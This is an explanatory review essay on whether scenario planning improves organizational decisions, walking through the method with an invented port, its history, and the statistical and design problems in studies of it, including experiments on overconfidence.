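# Does scenario planning improve organizational decisions? The empirical evidence

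## What scenario planning is and what it is meant to change

Scenario planning is a way of preparing long-range decisions. A group writes or studies several contrasting accounts, called scenarios, of how the world around their organization could develop, then asks how each of their options would turn out in each scenario. An exercise typically has three or four scenarios. Government agencies took up the method in the 1950s, and large firms did so from the late 1960s.

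Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, who advocate scenario planning, write in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026) that scenarios help compensate for overconfidence and narrow thinking, update decision makers' understanding of their environment and lead to more flexible strategies. They also refer to the method's "proven advantages", though "proven" is a strong word here. In *Scenario success criteria* (2012), Bradfield, who trained as a scenario practitioner before writing a doctoral thesis on the subject, reports finding plenty of testimonials but very few empirical studies that checked them.

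### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

The word "scenario" has several meanings. Bradfield notes that game theorists use it for the setting of a simulation, and that financial analysts use it for a forecast rerun with different assumptions. The planning sense goes back to the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who in 1967 described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events showing, step by step, how a situation could come about and what each actor could do along the way to prevent or encourage it. In this sense, a scenario describes one way the future could unfold, and is usually one of a small contrasting set. It follows a chain of causes and effects from a starting point, normally the present, to an end date.

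A forecast states what will probably happen. "Container traffic will grow by 3 percent a year, give or take one percentage point" is a forecast, and people can later compare it with actual traffic. A single scenario doesn't state what will probably happen, so nobody can judge it right or wrong in the same way. A sensitivity test changes one input to a model, such as growth of 1 percent instead of 3, to see how much profits change. In a scenario, many things change together because one causes another. For example, a trade war cuts traffic, which bankrupts a shipping line, and the surviving lines merge and drop half their ports of call. A plan sets out what an organization intends to do, whereas a scenario mostly describes what the organization cannot control.

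These distinctions are less clear in practice. Some of the writers Bradfield reviews treat scenarios as a kind of judgmental forecast, and some techniques assign probabilities to scenarios.

### The eight stages, at an imaginary port

Practitioners call the standard method intuitive logics. It usually avoids probabilities and asks for outcomes that are "plausible", a word that carries more weight than it first seems to. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, and Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, lay out the same eight stages. Suppose that the board of a port has to decide whether to build a second container terminal. (The port is invented, and so are its numbers.)

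In stage one the group fixes the question and the time horizon, here thirty years. In stage two the members list driving forces, first alone and then together: tariffs, ship sizes, the regional population, a rival port's investments, the supply of truck drivers. In stage three the group clusters forces that influence one another. They draw arrows from cause to effect until each cluster ends in a single outcome, so that tariffs, factory locations and household spending might all lead to "volume of trade through the region". The outcome does not yet specify whether trade goes up or down. In stage four the group names the two most extreme outcomes for each cluster that still seem plausible, such as trade tripling or staying flat.

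Most of the narrowing happens in stage five, when the group ranks the clusters by how much they matter to the question and how uncertain their outcomes are, then keeps the two that rank high on both. The consultancy Deloitte describes a real port's "Port 2050" exercise that reduced seven drivers to two. Deloitte advises picking two that do not depend on each other; otherwise some of the combinations could hardly occur. For the imaginary port, the group keeps trade volume and the behaviour of the big shipping lines, which may continue to call directly or may shift to a rival hub up the coast and send only small feeder ships.

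In stage six the group crosses the two to form a two-by-two matrix with a scenario in each quadrant. In stage seven it notes what else would be true in each quadrant. In stage eight sub-groups write the stories with dates and causes, including which line leaves first, why, and how the government responds.

All this yields four stories and no decision. For that, Wright and colleagues describe a table with the options in the rows and the scenarios in the columns, and a ranking procedure to go with it. For each objective, the group ranks every pairing of an option with a scenario from best to worst, then adds up the ranks for each option. Three options and four scenarios make twelve pairings. If the port's only objective is the return on its money, the result might look like this:

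| Option | Trade triples, direct calls | Trade triples, rival hub | Trade flat, direct calls | Trade flat, rival hub | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the whole terminal now | 1 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 33 |
| Build one berth, reserve land for more | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Do not expand | 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 24 |

The single berth has the lowest sum, so the board leans towards it for now. The whole terminal is the best option in the first scenario and the worst in the other three.

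Adding up the ranks relies on two unstated assumptions. It treats the gaps between ranks as equal, although a single place may separate ruin from mild disappointment. It also gives all four scenarios the same weight, although nobody has argued that they are equally likely. If we treat the ranks as amounts and split the remaining weight equally among the last three scenarios, the whole terminal comes out ahead only when the first scenario gets more than about 81 percent. A board that is nearly certain of booming trade and loyal shipping lines should still build it. The choice therefore depends on probabilities, even if the group kept them out of the stories and nobody writes them down.

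Real exercises often use a rougher comparison. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues describe a workshop they ran at a US ocean port that was weighing 15 infrastructure investments. Each expert spread 100 points over the investments according to their usefulness in one scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The whole group then looked for robust investments, meaning those useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none, and separated them from investments useful only in a particular scenario.

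### From RAND to the Fortune 1000

The American branch of the method began at the RAND Corporation, a research group that worked for the US Air Force. After the Second World War, the Defense Department had to choose weapons that would take years to develop, for a political world nobody could foresee, against rivals who were developing their own. Kahn, then RAND's leading authority on civil defence, wrote scenarios for an early-warning system in the 1950s. He thought that military planning was based on wishful thinking, and used scenarios of accidental nuclear war to make the point. In France, in the same years, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre for what he called *la prospective*. Berger wanted to describe a good future that policymakers could work towards. Bradfield recounts that Berger's successors carried the approach into the French national plan for 1960 to 1965.

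Companies turned to scenarios because forecasts had disappointed them. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), an archival history, describes planners at the end of the 1960s who believed that their firms had spent millions preparing for futures that would never come. Energy companies, for instance, had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because forecasts showed those industries growing, and ended up with chronic overcapacity. Royal Dutch Shell had concluded from a study begun in 1967 that the oil industry could not keep expanding as it had. Pierre Wack, a planner in its French company, tried Kahn's technique on France, but managers learned little from the first attempt that they did not already know. A later set of scenarios reached Shell's senior management in 1972, the year before the oil crisis that made its planners famous.

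Companies adopted scenario planning quickly after that. Phadnis and colleagues report that 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies used it by 1981. Bradfield, drawing on the same survey researchers, gives 46 percent for the industrial firms on the list and more than 75 percent for the largest hundred. The 38 and 46 percent figures may count different sets of firms, but either way scenario planning was common in big American companies within a decade. Malaska (1985), in *Multiple scenario approach and strategic behaviour in European companies*, reports similar interest in Western Europe. A separate survey, described in Harvard Business Review, also found 38 percent of firms using scenario and contingency planning in 1993, but users ranked it only 15th of 25 management tools for satisfaction. Use jumped after the attacks of September 2001.

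Adoption does not show that scenario planning works, because firms adopt tools for many reasons. The early adopters were mostly large companies in capital-intensive industries with planning horizons of ten years or more, so they differed from other firms before they began using scenarios. The surveys also differ in what they count. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found more than two dozen techniques in use and regretted that most practitioners knew only the one that Shell had made standard. A finding about one kind of scenario workshop may therefore not apply to another.

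### The claimed chain from scenario to result

In *A Theory of Scenario Planning*, Chermack (2003) criticized practitioners for describing the steps of scenario planning as if that explained why it worked. He proposed a causal model in which scenarios produce learning, learning changes people's mental models, changed mental models improve decisions, and better decisions improve the company's performance. A mental model is a person's working picture of how their environment behaves and why.

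"Decisions" covers several things here that can come apart. If we split them up, and fold learning into the change of mental model, the chain has five links:

1. Working with scenarios changes people's mental models. The port's directors had taken it for granted that the big ships would keep coming. Now they understand how a shipping line chooses its hub.
2. The changed mental models change their judgments. They trust the traffic forecast less, or think less well of the whole terminal.
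3. The changed judgments change the choice. The board votes for one berth where it would have voted for the terminal.
4. The organization acts on the choice. Money moves, the land stays in reserve, and the next chief executive does not quietly revive the old project.
5. The action improves results, compared with what would have happened without the exercise.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A director may learn a great deal about shipping and still trust the forecast. The board may doubt the forecast and still approve the terminal because a minister has already promised it to voters. The board may choose well and the port may carry out the choice, but a recession may then wipe out the gain. Results can also mislead in the other direction, since a port that never used its scenarios may prosper because trade boomed.

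Chermack's final proposition is that if each step is positively associated with the next, then scenarios can be positively associated with a firm's performance. The earlier associations do not guarantee this. Correlations run from −1 to 1. If scenario use correlates at 0.5 with learning, and learning at 0.5 with good decisions, the correlation between scenario use and good decisions can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It could be negative if, say, the workshops taught people a lot but used up the time they needed for the decision itself. If each step affects later ones only through the next step, the correlations multiply, so five links of 0.5 give an end-to-end correlation of about 0.03. A survey of company profits might therefore find no effect even if every link worked moderately well.

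Most studies test only one link, so it matters which one. Experiments usually measure judgments or choices, which come early in the chain. Surveys of firms tend to compare scenario use with profits or growth without measuring the steps in between. When Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenarios influence managerial judgment, they found three, all with students as subjects. They set aside company performance and asked whether the process has any effect on expert judgment at all, a question they called "much more basic".

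### How a study can test a link

The weakest way to test a link is to ask participants afterwards whether the workshop helped, because people who have given up a day for something tend to say that it did. A pretest-posttest design is better because it asks the same people the same questions before and after the workshop. If the port's directors rate their confidence in the traffic forecast at 8 out of 10 on Monday and 6 on Friday, their confidence has fallen, but the cause could be something other than the workshop, such as a rival port going bankrupt that week.

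A control group deals with that problem. Comparable people answer the same questions at the same times but skip the scenario work. The bankruptcy then affects both groups, so only the difference between them is evidence for scenarios. If the control group members carry on with their normal work in the meantime, the study can show only that a scenario workshop is better than no workshop. To show that scenarios add anything to a day of structured discussion, the study needs a control group that spends the day in another kind of structured discussion.

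The two groups also have to be alike at the start. If directors sign up for the workshop themselves, it may attract the curious and open-minded ones, who would have scored differently anyway. Researchers call this a selection effect. Assigning directors to groups at random, by coin toss for example, leaves only chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow.

An experiment can also use these tools to study one part of the method. Derbyshire and colleagues tested the fourth stage, where people name extreme outcomes, with three versions of the instructions, which asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. That design can show the effect of the wording, but not whether people who go through all eight stages decide better than people who go through none.

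Field studies with real decision makers usually require some compromise in their design. In the workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran, each expert answered a questionnaire a few days beforehand, read and discussed one scenario, answered again, saw how the investments had fared in all the scenarios, and answered a third time. The researchers randomly assigned about 10 to 15 experts to each scenario, balancing the mix of shippers, carriers, planners and others. The workshops had no control group because the host agencies wanted every expert's advice. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups on the second questionnaire points to the scenario each group received. But without a control group, a change that all the groups share by the end could come from the scenarios, from a day's discussion with well-informed colleagues, or from answering the same questions again.

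## What counts as a better decision, and why the benefit is hard to measure

A control group makes a fair comparison possible, but researchers still have to decide what to compare. Suppose that fifty port boards hold a scenario exercise before voting on a new terminal, and fifty similar boards vote without one. Researchers could ask the directors how well they think they decided, examine how the boards reached their decisions, check the votes against a right answer if one exists, or wait thirty years and look at the accounts. Researchers who choose different measures can all report "better decisions" and mean different things. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, describes the evidence on whether scenarios counter biases as mixed, which may be partly because studies measure different things.

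### Four standards for a better decision

Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), the European Environment Agency's review of 52 works that evaluate scenarios, describes a 2006 study by Chermack and colleagues in which participants in a scenario project rated their own strategic conversation skills before and after it. The ratings rose on average. The researchers suggested checking such ratings against an objective measure of performance.

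Which method rates best also depends on whether participants are asked about clarity or usefulness. In the same review, Groves and colleagues (2008) asked managers, technical staff and elected officials connected with a Californian water agency to rate three ways of presenting climate uncertainty: traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and scenarios that analysts had derived from computer models. The participants found traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and the most objective, but said these gave them less of what they needed for planning than the other two did.

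A process standard is a way to judge a decision by how people made it. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, use a model by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who called the careful search for and use of information "vigilance". In this model, decision makers become vigilant only if they think that a better solution exists and that they have time to look for it. Under a process standard, a recession that nobody could have foreseen doesn't count against a board. But somebody has to decide which steps make a process good. If the checklist includes "considered several different futures", every scenario exercise passes, whether or not it improved the board's decision.

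In an experiment, researchers can design a task that has a right answer. Healey and Hodgkinson, in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which players had to switch to a new strategy to win. Goodwin and colleagues (2019) compared people's production orders with the optimal order, and the review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that scenarios moved the orders further from it.

These tests give clear answers, but only about the task. A technique that only made people more inclined to switch would look good in a game that rewards switching and bad in one that rewards patience. Real markets sometimes reward patience too, and Wright and colleagues point out that in calm conditions some inertia can save managers from costly blunders. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction between "small-world"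 uncertainty, where people can list every possibility but don't know which will occur, and "large-world" uncertainty, where nobody can complete the list. Better game design can't remove this second limit, because researchers can calculate a best answer only in a small world and scenario planning is meant for large ones.

The last standard is the outcome, in this case whether the terminal made money. The board cares about this most, but a good decision can still turn out badly.

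The title of Harries (2003), *Correspondence to What? Coherence to What?*, refers to the difficulty of choosing a standard for decisions. Both terms come from research on judgment. A judgment has correspondence if it matches the facts, as when a forecaster predicts rain and it rains. Judgments have coherence if they do not contradict one another. Thinking "a trade war and a recession" more likely than "a recession" would be a contradiction. Scenarios are hard to judge by either test because they make no predictions to compare with the facts and usually have no probabilities to check for contradictions. A decision can still meet the correspondence test by matching a best answer or leading to a good result, if researchers can establish what that answer or result is.

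According to the European Environment Agency, Harries reviewed nine benefits that theorists had claimed, including less overconfidence, better communication through storytelling, and better recognition of which trends matter. Laboratory findings may support some of them, but Harries found no evidence from practice. The benefits also need different tests, because a company could get better at telling stories about the future without getting better at choosing investments.

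Hulme and Dessai, in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, found the same problem in judging the official British climate scenarios published between 1991 and 2002. Someone who sees scenarios as a product will ask whether the climate changed as described, or whether decisions based on them held up, while someone who values the process of making them will ask whether the people involved learned anything. The same set of scenarios could predict the climate badly and still have taught those people something.

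### Why outcomes mislead

Suppose a scenario exercise raises a port's chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 percent, and we compare one port that held an exercise with one that did not. If their outcomes are independent, the port that held the exercise does better 30 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and worse 20 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5). The other half of the time, both do well or both do badly. The comparison therefore makes a fairly large benefit look like a harm one time in five.

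Luck averages out over many decisions, but a port may decide on a new terminal only once a decade. Results also come slowly, and by then the directors may have retired and dozens of other decisions, by the port and its rivals, will have affected the accounts.

The counterfactual benefit of a scenario exercise is the difference between a port's profit with the exercise and its profit without it, and we can observe only one of the two. Shell, for example, had scenarios before the 1973 oil crisis, so we can't know how it would have done in the crisis without them.

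Secrecy also makes the benefit harder to measure. A list of the futures a company fears and the options it has rejected would interest its competitors. *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* (Hodgkinson and Wright, 2002) describes a scenario exercise at a large company that Wright and colleagues call only "Beta Co" in their account, so readers cannot look up what became of it. The European Environment Agency found no study that thoroughly checked how organizations performed after using scenarios to look for robust strategies.

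### How many decisions a trial would need

A large randomized trial would deal with luck and, on average, with the missing counterfactual. *Statistical primer*, a 2018 guide to sample sizes, gives a formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of decisions in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a good outcome without and with scenarios, and p̄ is the average of the two. The constant a is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5 percent risk of announcing an effect when there is none. The constant b is 0.842 if they want 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 50 to 60 percent:

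n = (1.96 × √0.495 + 0.842 × √0.49)² / 0.1² = (1.3790 + 0.5894)² / 0.01 ≈ 387.5

The trial needs about 390 comparable decisions in each group, or nearly 780 in all. If each port makes one such decision per decade, the researchers need 780 ports, ten years to collect the decisions, and at least another ten to see how they turn out. Detecting a smaller benefit, such as a rise from 50 to 55 percent, takes about 1,570 decisions per group, while detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent takes only about 93.

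The formula assumes that each decision succeeds or fails independently. This is optimistic, because one recession can make many investments fail at once, and decisions made by the same firm also tend to succeed or fail together. If researchers assigned whole firms to the two groups, and each firm contributed five decisions whose outcomes correlated at 0.2, the required number of decisions would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 700 per group.

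Small trials can miss a real benefit or exaggerate it. With 20 decisions in each group, researchers would detect the ten-point benefit only about one time in ten. The gap between the groups would have to exceed about 31 points to be statistically significant, so any benefit they did detect would appear at least three times its true size.

Judgments are much easier to study. If an exercise shifts people's scores on some scale by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), a study needs 63 people per group, according to the primer's formula for comparing averages. A researcher can find 126 people for an afternoon, which helps explain why so many experiments measure only the early steps in the chain.

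### Selection, demand effects and missing failures

Selection effects can make a wasteful method look profitable. The average gap between users and non-users equals the method's true effect on users plus the gap that would have existed without it. Suppose users would have earned a 12 percent return on capital without scenario planning, while non-users earn 9 percent. If the exercises waste money and lower users' return by one percentage point, users earn 11 percent and still appear two points ahead in a survey. The few surveys that compare firms' profits are open to this error.

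The bias can also make scenario planning look less useful than it is. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles and concluded that firms turn to scenarios when their surroundings become more uncertain, for example after an external shock. If the users are disproportionately firms in difficulty, their poor results may hide the method's benefit. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but not for differences they have not measured, such as an unusually curious chief executive.

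Random assignment removes selection effects but not demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. People who rate their conversation skills before and after a project about strategic conversation can easily guess that the researchers hope for higher ratings. Similarly, a port director who has spent a day on alternative futures knows that the researchers want to hear less confidence in the traffic forecast. A control group that does nothing doesn't solve this, because its members don't get the same hints. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the control group an activity that sounds just as promising, or by having outsiders judge the final choices without knowing which group made them.

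Selective publication can also make scenario planning look more successful than it is. Most of the case studies that Harries found covered a single case and reported success. Balarezo and Nielsen add that practitioners often write up their own interventions, and that these accounts are often biased. Suppose that of 100 exercises, 40 help and 60 do not, and that 30 percent of the helpful ones are published but only 5 percent of the others. The published record would then contain 12 successes and 3 failures. A reader would put the success rate at 80 percent, twice the true figure, even if every article were accurate.

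### The dispute over experiments

Experiments deal with selection, but some management scholars think they also remove what is worth studying. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that firms form their strategies in complex and changing surroundings, and that this complexity determines how they respond. In his view, a laboratory removes that complexity, so researchers had to study "real behaviour in real organizations, amidst their complexity", a passage that Derbyshire and colleagues quote and then answer. The vote at the imaginary port depends on a minister's promise, the chief executive's reputation and what the rival up the coast is building, none of which students face when they read four short scenarios and pick an investment.

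A more radical objection comes from critical realism, a philosophy of science associated with Roy Bhaskar. Critical realists think that causes are real but operate in open systems, where they combine with other causes and may have an effect on one occasion and none on the next. Byrne and Callaghan (2013), who draw on this philosophy, reject the idea that each outcome has a single cause, and argue that randomized trials owe their high standing to this idea. On this view, scenario planning may help only when certain people discuss a certain problem with a certain facilitator. Moving the experiment into a real boardroom would largely answer Mintzberg's objection but not this one, because the researchers would still be trying to isolate one cause.

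Derbyshire and colleagues agree that the world is open and complex, and that nobody should expect one stage of the method to produce the whole effect, but they think the parts are still worth testing. They compare scenario planning to treating a patient who may need both a drug and social support. Researchers can test each treatment separately, then check whether patients who receive both recover more often than they would if the two effects simply added up. A scenario study could use the same design, with some groups reading scenarios, some holding a structured discussion, some doing both and some doing neither. If reading alone reduced the share of groups choosing the whole terminal by 5 percentage points, discussion alone by 5, and the two together by 20, the extra 10 points would come from the combination.

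This is a good answer to the claim that experiments can find only single causes, but it requires large experiments. Detecting a combined effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting a simple effect of the same size. Leaving each of the standard method's eight stages in or out would also make 256 versions. Experimenters can test only a few of these, and they need a reason for choosing which ones.

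Case studies can supply the reason for an outcome. Derbyshire and colleagues point to Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), who used archives to study firms that kept their old strategies after their industries had changed. The archives suggested that past success was the cause. The researchers then gave two randomly assigned groups the same task, showing one a record of good past performance and the other a record of bad performance. The experiment confirmed that past success makes people slower to change.

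Conflicting experimental results are harder to deal with. A direct replication repeats all the features of an experiment that are thought to cause its effect. A conceptual replication tests the same theory with different materials or measures. Derbyshire and colleagues think scenario research should normally rely on conceptual replication, because the groups, the problems and the versions of the method all vary. They accept that a conceptual replication cannot strictly fail, since a different result may simply reflect a different setting. But they argue that a genuine effect should still appear more often than not, and that repeated misses count against a theory, so researchers cannot explain away every disappointing result. They apply this standard to their own field, where two teams, including theirs, failed to reproduce the mechanism Paul Schoemaker had proposed for his well-known results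 on overconfidence.

"More often than not" is a fair rule only for large studies. If an effect is real and each study has 80 percent power, two studies will both miss it only 4 percent of the time. At 10 percent power, they will both miss it 81 percent of the time, so two misses are almost no evidence that the effect is absent.

The two sides also disagree about the unit of analysis. Derbyshire and colleagues use the individual participant. They argue that scenario planning is meant to change how managers think, and that any effect of the group process should show up in its members' thinking. This makes experiments far more feasible, since a workshop of fifteen people yields fifteen observations instead of the one it would provide in a study of firms. However, those observations are not independent, because participants influence one another during the workshop. Measuring individuals' thinking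 also captures only the early steps by which scenario planning might improve an organization's decisions.

Derbyshire and colleagues want scenario experiments to use random sampling as well as random assignment. Random sampling makes the participants representative of the people the researchers hope to learn about. They know of no scenario experiment that had both. Most used students, and Schoemaker's questions included the number of medals won at a coming Olympics. Online recruitment brings in more varied participants, but they work alone, without the group discussion that real exercises depend on. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest that the ideal is an experiment inside a company that is holding a real scenario exercise, followed by conceptual replications in several others. Random assignment would be difficult there, because managers in the same company talk to each other and the control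 group would soon hear about the scenarios.

Mintzberg's objection is strongest for the later links, which involve ministers and budgets, and much weaker for claims like "writing scenarios makes people less overconfident". If writing scenarios has that effect on people in general, the effect should show up in a laboratory at least some of the time. The objection also counts against case studies, because if each organization's own complexity determines how it responds, a lesson from Shell may apply to a port no better than a lesson from a classroom does.

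### The case for studying failures

Hodgkinson and Healey, in *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, call the published success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because the stories show neither how scenario planning works nor what its limits are. They propose documenting failures carefully. If an exercise fails at one company and a similar one succeeds at another, the differences suggest what the method needs to work. They suggest looking at factors such as conditions inside and outside the organization, the personalities on the scenario team, and the consultants who run the sessions. They want researchers to follow up the resulting ideas with field studies, statistical models and experiments.

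Hodgkinson and Wright had already published an account of their own failed scenario planning exercise, at Beta Co. They warned that without such accounts, people might try the method without knowing its limits. Before the exercise, they interviewed the company's nine senior managers, who knew that the current strategy was failing but saw serious risks in every alternative. The exercise did not bring the benefits the researchers had expected. They argued that the managers found the choice so stressful that they avoided it, and that the chief executive's behaviour made this worse.

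Wright and colleagues later compared this case with a successful one. They concluded that interviews held beforehand can help show whether an organization is ready for a scenario exercise, which is more useful to a practitioner than another success story. The evidence is still thin, because it covers only two companies and the researchers categorized the interview quotations already knowing how each exercise had ended. The counterfactual problem also applies to failures, since Beta Co might have done even worse without the exercise.

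In a better test, researchers would interview managers at, say, forty companies, record in advance which scenario-planning exercises they expected to fail, and publish all forty results. They would not have to wait ten years for profit data, because they could see within months whether a management team was still putting off its decision.

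## Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Experiments on scenarios and overconfidence have had mixed results. Some people became less sure of their forecasts after working with scenarios, and others became more sure. The best-known experiments measured only how sure people were, not how accurate their forecasts were, so they can't show whether scenarios reduced overconfidence.

### Confidence and calibration

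People are overconfident when they are surer of their judgments than their accuracy warrants, and well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy.

Suppose that two directors of the imaginary port, Jon and Marta, each forecast ten growth rates for next year, such as those of container traffic, fuel prices and dock wages. For each rate they give a 90 percent range, meaning one that they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. A well-calibrated forecaster's ranges should contain the true figure about nine times in ten. Jon's ranges turn out to contain it five times and Marta's nine times, so Jon was overconfident and Marta was not. Her ranges could even have been narrower than his, because she may know more about ports.

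Suppose a scenario workshop leads both to double the width of their ranges. If their errors follow a bell curve, Jon's ranges will include the true figure about 82 percent of the time, much closer to the 90 percent he claims. Marta's will include it 99.9 percent of the time, so the workshop has made her underconfident. Her forecast of 2 to 4 percent traffic growth has become 1 to 5 percent, which is less useful to the board. A study that measured only the width of ranges would record the same change in both directors.

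A standard scoring rule for 90 percent ranges quantifies the trade-off. It adds one point for every percentage point of width and 20 points for every percentage point by which the true figure falls outside the range, so lower scores are better. If Jon and Marta each move both ends of a range outwards by 0.1 percentage points, the extra width adds 0.2 points, and the penalty for each miss falls by 2 points. Jon misses half the time, so his average penalty falls by 1 point and he should keep widening. Marta misses one time in ten, so her average penalty falls by 0.2 points and she breaks even. If she widens her ranges much further, her score gets worse.

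To show that scenarios reduce overconfidence, a study has to compare a fair number of the ranges people give with what happened. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave ten 90 percent ranges, five or fewer would contain the outcome only about once in 600 tries, so Jon is almost certainly overconfident. But eight or fewer would contain it about 26 percent of the time, so a score of eight is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

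### Two experiments with opposite results

The best-known evidence that scenarios lower confidence comes from Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). MBA students chose their own strategic issues and forecast the future values of related quantities, such as a profit margin or a market share. They gave a best estimate and a 90 percent range for each quantity, worked through a simulated scenario exercise, and then gave both again. The ranges were wider the second time.

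If these students began like Jon, as people usually do on such tasks, the wider ranges probably improved their calibration. But Schoemaker treated width as a sign of how uncertain the students felt, and wider ranges alone cannot show that the students judged their own limits more accurately. The experiment also had no control group. Some students may have widened their ranges because being asked again, after an exercise about how the future might surprise them, suggested that their first range was too narrow. Others may have done so because they had spent more time on the question, in which case an hour of reading market reports might have had the same effect.

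In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) studied 186 subjects, whom Phadnis and colleagues describe as undergraduate psychology students. The subjects read one or two scenarios about how a quantity, such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population, might change, while a control group read none. They then forecast that quantity over the next fifty years. Those who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none.

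People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one. This is a problem for scenario planning, because contrasting scenarios are meant to stop people from trusting any single story. It is weaker evidence than the overall rise in confidence, though. If the researchers divided their subjects evenly, each group had 62 people, which is barely enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. They could have missed a small drop in confidence from reading two scenarios instead of one. Still, a later experiment described in *Forecasting* supports this finding, since forecasters became surer of their first predictions after seeing an opposing scenario.

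### Why the results might differ

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because Schoemaker's experiment had no control group or because his students were familiar with the task. Nobody can now check whether the students would have widened their ranges without scenarios, but if they would have, his experiment provides no evidence about the effect of scenarios and there is no conflict.

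Familiarity with the subject could explain both results. An undergraduate who knows nothing about murder rates learns something from any page on the subject, and may feel surer for that reason alone. The control group in the Chicago case read no scenario, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a scenario from the effect of some information. Giving the control group a page of old crime statistics would have helped separate the two. The MBA students probably already had opinions about the issues they had chosen, so the exercise could make them less sure of those opinions. But familiarity does not explain why multiple scenarios left average confidence unchanged among the transport experts whom Phadnis and colleagues studied, who knew their subject well.

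It may also matter whether people develop a scenario or read someone else's. If Marta invents a way for the big shipping lines to leave, she may notice how easily she did it and suspect there are many other ways. A reader of the finished story sees only one path, with its causes neatly in order. This is a reasonable guess, but comparing these two experiments cannot test it, because they also differed in their subjects, questions, time horizons and use of a control group.

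The most convincing explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek separated confidence, which people reported on a rating scale, from subjective uncertainty, which they studied through ranges. In their experiment, confidence ratings rose whichever scenarios people read, whereas subjective uncertainty depended on the number and type of scenarios. For example, after reading about two possible futures for container shipping, Jon might feel that he finally understands the industry and raise his confidence from 5 to 7 out of 10. He might also have learned that traffic could collapse, and lower the bottom of his range. Schoemaker's finding is about ranges, and the rise in confidence that Kuhn and Sniezek found is about ratings, so they could both be right.

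Jon's confidence rating may affect how hard he argues for the new terminal and whether he asks for more information, while his range affects whether the board checks that the port could still repay its loans if traffic fell. A workshop could therefore improve the financial checks but make the meeting more dogmatic.

One weakness of ranges is that they depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2025 experiment on the fourth stage of the standard method, Derbyshire and colleagues gave 264 graduates, recruited online, a diagram of the forces acting on British house prices and the median price for August 2021, then asked them for a high and a low value for August 2022. Those asked for "surprising" values gave ranges about twice as wide, on average, as those asked for "plausible" ones. "Plausible" and "probable" produced fairly similar ranges, although the standard method relies on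 "plausible" to stretch people's thinking further than probabilities would. The researchers made predictions about the width of the ranges, not about how often they contained the true figure. If changing one word can double a range, part of any widening after a scenario exercise may reflect how people understood the question.

An experiment on calibration would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign people to write scenarios, read scenarios or discuss the same facts without scenarios, then ask each person for ten 90 percent ranges for quantities that official statistics will reveal within a year. As with the port decisions, detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of ranges that contain the true value would take about 390 independent results per group. One person's results are not independent, because someone who is overconfident about fuel prices is probably overconfident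 about wages too. If they correlated at 0.2, the researchers would need 2.8 times as many results, or about 109 people per group. The experiment would still be much quicker than scoring the fifty-year forecasts from 1996, the last of which fall due in 2046.

### Two errors that might cancel out

Schoemaker also suggested that scenarios would widen people's ranges by using one set of biases to counteract another. People normally think too narrowly about the future, but they also find detailed stories too believable, so a vivid story about a neglected outcome might move their estimates in the right direction.

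The bias he had in mind is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Suppose a story about the port has four steps: a trade war breaks out, a shipping line goes bankrupt, the survivors merge, and the merged company stops calling at the port. If each step has a 50 percent chance, given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. But each step seems to follow naturally from the last, so a reader might put the story at 20 percent. If that reader also gave the trade war only a 15 percent chance, they would be committing the fallacy, because the story cannot happen without the trade war.

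Inflated probabilities can widen a range. Suppose Jon's 90 percent range for traffic growth is 1 to 5 percent, with a 5 percent chance on each side. After reading the story, he gives growth below 1 percent a 15 percent chance, so he has to lower the bottom of his range to leave only 5 percent below it again. If the true chance of growth below 1 percent was 14 percent all along, the story has corrected most of his mistake, even though he changed his estimate for a bad reason.

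But the two errors may differ in size. If Marta had correctly put the chance at 5 percent, the same story could raise her estimate to 15 percent and make her forecast worse. The effect also depends on the story. Jon already expects growth, so a vivid account of a trade boom could make him more certain of it. If this explanation is right, scenarios will help some people and harm others, depending on their prior beliefs and the stories they use.

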